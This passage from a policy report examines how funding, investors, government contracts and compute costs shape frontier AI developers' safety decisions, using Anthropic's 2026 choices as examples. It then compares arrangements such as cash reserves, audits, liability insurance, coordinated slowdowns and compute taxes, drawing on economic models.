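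Anthropic raised $30 billion in the same month, and a promise to stop work on its next model could have worried the investors. But there is no public evidence that any investor asked for the change. Under earlier versions of the policy, the board approved changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the trustees should at least have had a chance to object. Anthropic said it made the change because of competition, a reason that a developer with no investors could also give. The timing alone is weak evidence that money caused the change.

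### Slowing down alone

Anthropic has since called on the major developers to slow or temporarily pause frontier research, warning that AI might soon design and train its own successors, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). It made the call in *When AI builds itself*, a report it published in June 2026, three days after filing confidentially for its listing. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that Anthropic would itself pause only if its competitors verifiably did the same.

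That September, Dario Amodei divided the work into three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Anthropic would take the first alone by giving outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. The second, limits on the rate of progress, required other companies in democratic countries to join in, and the third required agreement with authoritarian governments. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A developer that slowed down alone would have no assurance of keeping that advantage.

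As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus, the company still did not plan to slow down alone when it went public. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic told investors that the regulation it supports could "affect how and when we develop or release new models" and slow its growth. The company is thus willing to ask for rules that would cost it money, as long as its rivals have to follow them too.

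Some critics think a serious pause by one company might persuade others to join. In *what if anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant suggested that Elon Musk might cooperate, since he has often said that superintelligence is very dangerous. No leading developer has tried such a pause, so both sides are guessing about how rivals would react.

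In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This promise does not depend on what rivals do, but it covers a much more extreme situation than a single model that needs a few more months of work.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but they later disagreed about how the military could use Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans (Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026)).

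Amodei refused to give way. In February 2026, President Trump directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The designation bars defense contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

#### The revenue at risk

Anthropic could afford to lose the contract itself. Its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $4.7 billion, so the full $200 million equaled about four days of sales. By the third quarter, it equaled little more than one day.

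The designation threatened much more than the contract, because other customers might also avoid a supplier that the government called a security risk. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended, and that customers might delay or cancel purchases or demand extra contract protections (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Losing just 1 percent of its business would have cost Anthropic about $170 million a quarter at its third-quarter rate, nearly the value of the whole contract.

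The company shows no sign of a loss large enough to threaten it. Its revenue rose by 144 percent in the second quarter, just after the designation. Total revenue doesn't show whether the dispute slowed that growth or whether the refusal added to it by attracting customers who approved.

#### The court cases

The Pentagon had relied on two legal designations, so Anthropic challenged them in two courts. In August, a federal judge in California called one of them "unlawful retaliation" and found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Nolan adds that the judge found a violation of the company's First Amendment rights.

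On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to keep it from doing authorized military work. The Pentagon can therefore continue removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it for defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). By late October, Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

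This is the best-documented case of a frontier developer accepting a financial risk to keep a safety restriction. Anthropic knew it could lose the contract, refused anyway, and kept refusing after the government retaliated. The case is weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do if the restriction threatened its survival, because the company had just raised $30 billion and the Pentagon was a small customer. Refusing would have been much harder if it had meant losing access to Amazon's or Google's chips.

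### Models that developers held back

Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the spring of 2022. It used the model for safety research but did not sell it, and explained in 2023 that it had not wanted to speed up progress in AI capabilities. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

By delaying Claude's release, Anthropic may have given up the chance to launch the first widely popular chatbot, though Claude might not have matched ChatGPT's success even if it had come out first. Anthropic had raised $580 million in April 2022, so it did not need the sales to pay its bills. The explanation for the delay comes from Anthropic, and outsiders cannot check whether doubts about the product also played a part.

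In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave up the sales it could have made to everyone else. Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorized group still got access on the day of the announcement, through a contractor for an outside vendor.

The cost of this decision is unclear. Anthropic was short of compute for much of 2026, and may not have had enough to sell a large new model to all its customers. Describing a model as too dangerous for general release also attracts publicity. Anthropic could therefore have lost little by restricting the model, even if it had good safety reasons for doing so.

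Anthropic also disclosed in its prospectus that it had postponed the pre-training of a new frontier model by more than a month while it strengthened its protections against theft of the model's weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Pre-training is the first large stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data. A thief who copied the finished weights could run the model without any of Anthropic's safeguards.

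Anthropic has not published the cost. At its third-quarter size and growth rate, a one-month halt in growth would have reduced that month's revenue by about $0.8 billion, and later months' revenue by more. The real cost may have been much lower, because the company could have used the idle chips for experiments and may have made up some of the lost time before release.

Safety and profit also partly favored the same choice here. Stolen weights could help a competitor as well as a terrorist, so even a developer that cared only about money would have some reason to protect them. The delay is good evidence that Anthropic will spend time on security, but weaker evidence that it will give up profit to protect people who aren't its customers.

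In September 2026, however, three sources told reporters that Anthropic was considering releasing a new model before its listing to counter the success of GPT-6 Astra (The Straits Times, *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say*, 2026). Amodei had recently called for an industry-wide slowdown. The report suggests that commercial pressure affected Anthropic's thinking about timing, but it contains no evidence that the company cut any safety tests short.

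### What the public record leaves out

Some of these cases became public because OpenAI's board fought its chief executive in the open and a researcher who resigned from the company described its shortage of compute. Most of the examples in Anthropic's favor come from Anthropic, which benefits from a reputation for caution. Amodei wrote in November that the company had "at many points" given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. A claim in a prospectus deserves more trust than one in an essay because investors can sue if it is false, but a company still chooses which of its good decisions to describe.

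These few cases show that staff and investors without votes can reverse a board's decision, and that a developer with plenty of cash can refuse an important customer. They can't show how often money changes a safety decision, because outsiders can't tell when a company has quietly released a model too early. None of them involves a developer that was nearly out of cash when its tests found a serious danger, which is when funding should matter most.

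Board minutes would help to show whether money influenced a particular decision, since they could record when directors first heard about a danger, whether anyone had calculated the cost of a delay, and who objected. Lawyers often keep minutes brief, so emails and private notes may be more informative. Outsiders learned more about OpenAI's early funding from Greg Brockman's 2017 notes, which came out in Musk's lawsuit, than from the company's public announcements.

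Researchers could measure how common delays are if they had the planned and actual launch dates of every model, including those released on time, and the reason for each change. They could then check whether developers delay less often, or for shorter periods, when a funding round is close or a revenue target is at risk.

Safety budgets would be the most useful record for judging promises like OpenAI's. A developer could publish how much compute its safety teams requested and received, and how much it had promised them, in chip-hours as well as percentages. It would also need to define safety research the same way each year, or it could appear to meet a target by relabeling other work.

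Anthropic's embedded evaluators might be able to see some of these records. Amodei says they have started work, and their role includes checking whether the company keeps its safety commitments. How much the public learns will depend on what Anthropic lets them publish.

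## Which funding arrangements would leave more room for safety decisions?

A developer that keeps enough cash can afford a delay, and Anthropic already has enough for most delays. But cash doesn't stop rivals from taking its customers while it waits. Only a rule that slows every developer can do that, and no government has adopted one.

| Arrangement | Pressure it relieves | Who pays | Has anyone tried it? |
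|---|---|---|---|
| Cash reserve for delays | Fixed bills | Shareholders | Anthropic has the cash but hasn't announced a reserve for delays |
| Compute contracts that allow postponement | Fixed bills | The developer, through higher prices | Partly, in Anthropic's contract with SpaceX |
| Funding targets that allow for safety delays | Conditional funding | The funder, who waits longer | No public example |
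| Fixed share of compute for safety | Competition for chips inside the company | Customers or other research | OpenAI promised one |
| Outside audits for all | Rivals that skip tests | Developers | They are just beginning |
| Liability and compulsory insurance | The temptation to ignore harm to outsiders | Developers and their customers | Yes, for nuclear power |
| Coordinated slowing | Fear of rivals | Everyone who wants better models sooner | No |
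| Charge on compute | The race to buy more compute | Developers and their customers | No public example |
| Windfall clause | Little, until profits are enormous | Shareholders | OpenAI's profit cap was similar |

### Cash set aside for a delay

The right size for a reserve depends on the longest delay the developer wants to be able to afford:

reserve = months of delay × (monthly bills − monthly sales during the delay)

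For Millbrook's four-month repair, that was 4 × ($40 million − $25 million), or $60 million, and it had only $40 million.

Anthropic will need a larger reserve from October 2027, when its compute bill rises. If its sales were still at the level of the third quarter of 2026, a one-quarter delay would use about $17 billion, or 7 percent of what it held after its listing. Holding $17 billion in reserve would cost shareholders about $1.9 billion a year if they want a 15 percent return and the cash earns 4 percent.

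Anthropic is already using some of this freedom. It has postponed training its next flagship model until January 2027, according to *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* (Hindustan Times, 2026). *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" and that more than 100 employees are moving to safety work. This may be the postponement of more than a month mentioned in Anthropic's prospectus. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

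Even if sales stopped growing for six weeks, Anthropic would need only about $2.4 billion, or 1 percent, of its reserves. Amodei published the news eleven days after the listing, which fits the idea that money makes caution easier, though Anthropic might have made the same choice with less cash.

Managers can also spend a reserve on something else, such as more compute to serve waiting customers. A developer could prevent this by putting the money in a restricted account and letting only its trust or safety committee release it. Anthropic already keeps cash in a restricted account to protect Broadcom, so the legal tools exist.

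### Compute contracts that can wait

A right to postpone compute purchases reduces the bills due during a delay. For example, Millbrook could pay 10 percent more all year for $15 million a month of its compute in return for the right to postpone it. That right would cost $18 million a year and cover the whole monthly shortfall during a delay. Holding a $60 million reserve would cost only $6.6 million a year, but a four-month delay would use up the $60 million. On these numbers, the right to postpone is cheaper only if Millbrook expects such a delay more than about once every five years.

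Anthropic's right to cancel its SpaceX contract gives it some of this flexibility. The company probably can't get the same terms everywhere, because data center lenders rely on firm payments.

A developer could also resell its spare compute. It could have found buyers easily in 2026, when compute was scarce, but it would get much less in a slump, or if every developer slowed down and tried to sell at the same time.

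### Funding targets that allow for a delay

A funder could agree to postpone its deadlines by the length of any safety delay. In the earlier example, a one-quarter delay left a fast-growing developer with $52.9 billion of revenue over twelve months, so it would miss a $60 billion target. If the funder measured the twelve months ending one quarter later, the developer would meet the target with $70.8 billion.

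A clause that protects safety delays would also need to protect the funder, because a developer could describe an ordinary engineering problem as a safety delay. Outside evaluators could certify the reason for a delay. Google and Amazon could add such a clause to their agreements with Anthropic at little cost, since both would still receive their shares when they paid.

### A fixed budget for safety research

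OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its compute shows that a fixed budget does little if nobody can enforce it. It is also hard to know how large the budget should be. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models how a regulator could divide one developer's compute among customers, safety research and capability research.

The model covers the same 18 months of full-speed progress as Gan's model of racing developers. Three equations drive it:

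- pace of capability = φ(F) × (xK)^½
- monthly growth of safety knowledge = 0.086 × (½ + ½√(s ÷ 5%))
- danger per month = (h(F) + k(F) × pace) × e^(−S)

F is the level of capability, K is total compute, and x and s are the shares of compute for capability research and safety. φ(F) rises with capability because better models speed up research. One part of the danger, h(F), depends on the time spent at each level of capability, and the other, k(F), depends on how much capability the developer adds. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both.

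At full speed, capability research gets 50 percent of compute, customers get 45 percent and safety gets 5 percent. Raising the safety share to 14.8 percent makes safety knowledge grow 36 percent faster. By the end of the 18 months, the danger per month is 43 percent lower than it would otherwise be.

The next table compares rules that take the extra compute from customers. Each rule reduces the value customers receive during the period by 11.5 percent.

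| Safety's share of compute | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout (full speed) | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 58% |
| 25.8% at first, then 5% | 52% |
| Over a third at first, falling in steps to 5% | 51% |

Early spending works better because the knowledge it produces reduces danger for the rest of the period. Customers also lose less early on, when there is less compute and the models are weaker.

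If customers could use more than 63.5 percent of all compute once capability research ends, finishing that research on time is worth a lot to them, and they should give up the extra compute for safety. Otherwise, or if capability research takes more than 64 percent of compute to begin with, slowing that research is cheaper. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That suggests the company should take the extra compute from research, although the 73 percent also includes free users and internal work. It could then increase its safety budget without giving up current sales.

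The 75 percent assumption is the same as in Gan's racing model. If the chance at full speed is 25 percent, the best customer-funded rule lowers it to 14 percent. The model has only one developer and represents its rivals with a rule that no capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

A regulator could fix the share that goes to safety research before knowing how productive that research will be. In Gan's tests, this raised the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.3 percentage points compared with choosing the share later, as long as safety work didn't also make models more capable. When it did, committing early raised the chance by much more.

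Anthropic estimates, based on rough labels, that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026. A rule requiring developers to spend a set share of compute on safety would need a stricter definition of safety work. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring developers to publish the code and results of all work counted toward that share. A developer that counted capability research as safety work would then have to share it with every competitor. But developers might leave out their most relevant safety experiments to avoid revealing how their best models work.

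### Outside audits for every developer

Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, six AI and chip companies agreed to have independent auditors assess their safety controls. They have until December 31 to form internal safety teams and hire the auditors, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their controls are due a month later. The accord is voluntary, and Gan notes that it does not specify an amount of compute for safety.

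Illinois will go further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

An audit does little to slow a release if the developer can ignore it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found this weakness in a proposed framework that would require tests by CAISI, the US government's center for evaluating AI. Under the framework, CAISI couldn't block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the tests weren't finished by a deadline. The requirement's effect would therefore depend on whether CAISI had enough staff and tools to finish the tests in time.

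If auditors could make every developer wait, the developer with $10 billion in the earlier example could last six months instead of two.

Audits can favor the largest companies, because much of the cost is the same regardless of company size. An audit that cost $20 million would take two thirds of Millbrook's $30 million operating profit, while Anthropic earns that much revenue in about three hours. Illinois reduces this problem by covering only large developers.

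### Liability and insurance

Suppose an attack using Millbrook's unrepaired model would cause $2 billion of damage to hospitals, and a four-month delay would lower the chance of such an attack from 5 percent to 1 percent. The delay would cost $60 million and prevent $80 million of expected damage. Millbrook has little financial reason to wait if the hospitals bear the damage.

Liability would make Millbrook pay for the damage, but the company is worth only $500 million, so it can't lose more than that. The delay therefore saves it $20 million in expected payments, which is still less than the $60 million the delay costs. If the law also required insurance for the full $2 billion, the insurer would bear the risk and could charge about $80 million less for the repaired model, so Millbrook would save money by waiting.

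American nuclear plants have worked under a similar system since 1957. Their operators must carry insurance and share the cost of a large accident up to a limit. AI would be harder to insure because insurers have few past accidents to base prices on, and it can be difficult to prove that a model caused an attack. No insurer could pay for the worst catastrophes.

### Slowing down together

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two developers that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them. Each can change its speed at any time, and safety advances at a fixed fraction, g, of full speed. When the leading model gets ahead of safety, both developers risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

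A developer's profits grow at rate α when it advances at full speed, and shrink at rate β when its rival does. The result depends on the effective hazard, a single constant rate that summarizes the danger of racing. The last two columns use invented values of 3 percent a month for α and 2 percent for β.

| Effective hazard | What can last | Safety at half of full speed | Safety at nine tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
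| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing | Below 0.5% a month | Below 0.1% |
| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing | 0.5% to 1.5% | 0.1% to 0.3% |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing | Above 1.5% | Above 0.3% |

Pacing means keeping capability from getting ahead of safety. In the middle range, both developers would earn more by pacing, but one that slows down while the other races loses its lead. A government could help most in this range by giving each developer a reason to expect the other to pace too. Faster safety progress also helps because it reduces what a developer gains by racing.

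Keeping models secret makes pacing harder. If each developer keeps new models internal for six months and safety advances at half speed, a cheater can gain three months of full-speed progress before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten this gap.

The model has no debts or compute bills, but in it, developers who care more about future profits find pacing easier to sustain. A developer about to run out of cash can't plan far ahead. Reserves could therefore make a pacing agreement easier to keep, as well as paying for a delay. The model also leaves out the harm a disaster does to everyone else. Developers who cared about that harm would find pacing more attractive.

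#### Who sets the pace

Competitors that agree to delay their products may break competition law, because such agreements can keep prices high. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. His November outline for legislation includes risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on AI improving itself and a slower pace at the frontier. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* also says that no single lab or company should decide the pace.

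In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei called for a slowdown. Fudenberg and Koh mention similar warnings that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies' profits.

How much a limit on capability research protects the largest developers' lead depends partly on which developers it covers. The AI Futures Project proposes that American developers use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and 25 percent for published safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for capability research. Under that rule, a developer with ten times as much compute as another could also use ten times as much for capability research, and the smaller one could no longer catch up by putting most of its compute there. A rule that applied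 only to developers at the frontier would leave smaller ones free to catch up.

This proposal has an unusual financial advantage, because developers could keep selling their current models while they slowed down. In the first half of 2026, at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute spending went to serving paying customers. If that share rose to 70 percent, Anthropic would have at least 2.6 times as much compute to sell. Its revenue would probably rise by less, since it would have to lower prices to find enough buyers.

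#### Rivals abroad

A slowdown in the United States could let Chinese developers take the lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese developers are four to eight months behind, but would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped, because they would have no new American models and methods to learn from. On that estimate, the United States could slow down for about a year at most without an international agreement.

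Belfield proposes allowing exports of advanced chips only to countries that follow certified safety rules. This would give other countries a reason to adopt such rules, though a weaker one if they can make their own chips.

### Charges on compute

A tax on compute would make every developer buy less of it, but that could reduce safety research as well as capability research. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model this choice with two equations:

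- performance = B × (compute for performance)ᵇ
- safety = A × (compute for safety)ᵃ ÷ performance^θ

A and B measure how productive each kind of work is, and the exponents a and b measure how quickly the results grow with compute. θ measures how much harder it becomes to make a model safe as its performance improves. Safety here means the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster.

When developers are identical, a higher compute price increases safety only if θ is greater than a/b. Suppose a and b are both one half, so the threshold is 1. If θ is 2, doubling both kinds of compute lowers the odds of avoiding disaster by 29 percent, so making compute more expensive improves safety. If θ is one half, the same doubling raises the odds by 19 percent, so a compute tax would reduce safety. Nobody has established the value of θ for today's frontier models.

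The tax would also increase developers' bills. At 10 percent, it would cost Anthropic about $1 billion a quarter at its recent rate of spending. A charge only on compute for capability research would leave more room for safety decisions, because a developer would owe less when it paused that research. But auditors would have to distinguish that research from other work.

A government or supplier could instead give cheap compute to one careful developer. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy can make disaster very unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the favored developer can spend more on safety. A smaller subsidy can backfire by pushing rivals to cut corners. Helping a developer that is only somewhat more cautious than its rivals often reduces safety.

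These results come from solving the model by computer for many test values, not from mathematical proofs. In the model, everyone chooses their spending once, at the same time, and the prize for winning has a fixed size.

### Sharing extreme profits

A windfall clause commits a developer to give away part of its profits if they become extraordinarily large. Researchers at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute proposed the idea in 2020. Under a clause that covered half of annual profits above $500 billion, for example, a developer that made $600 billion in profit in a year would give away $50 billion.

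The clause would spread the gains from AI more widely, but it wouldn't help a developer through a delay. The payments would begin long after most of the difficult release decisions, and a developer struggling to pay its compute bills would never reach the threshold.

A much stricter clause could affect timing by making finishing first less valuable. It would also make raising money harder, as OpenAI found with its profit cap, because investors are paying mostly for distant profits.
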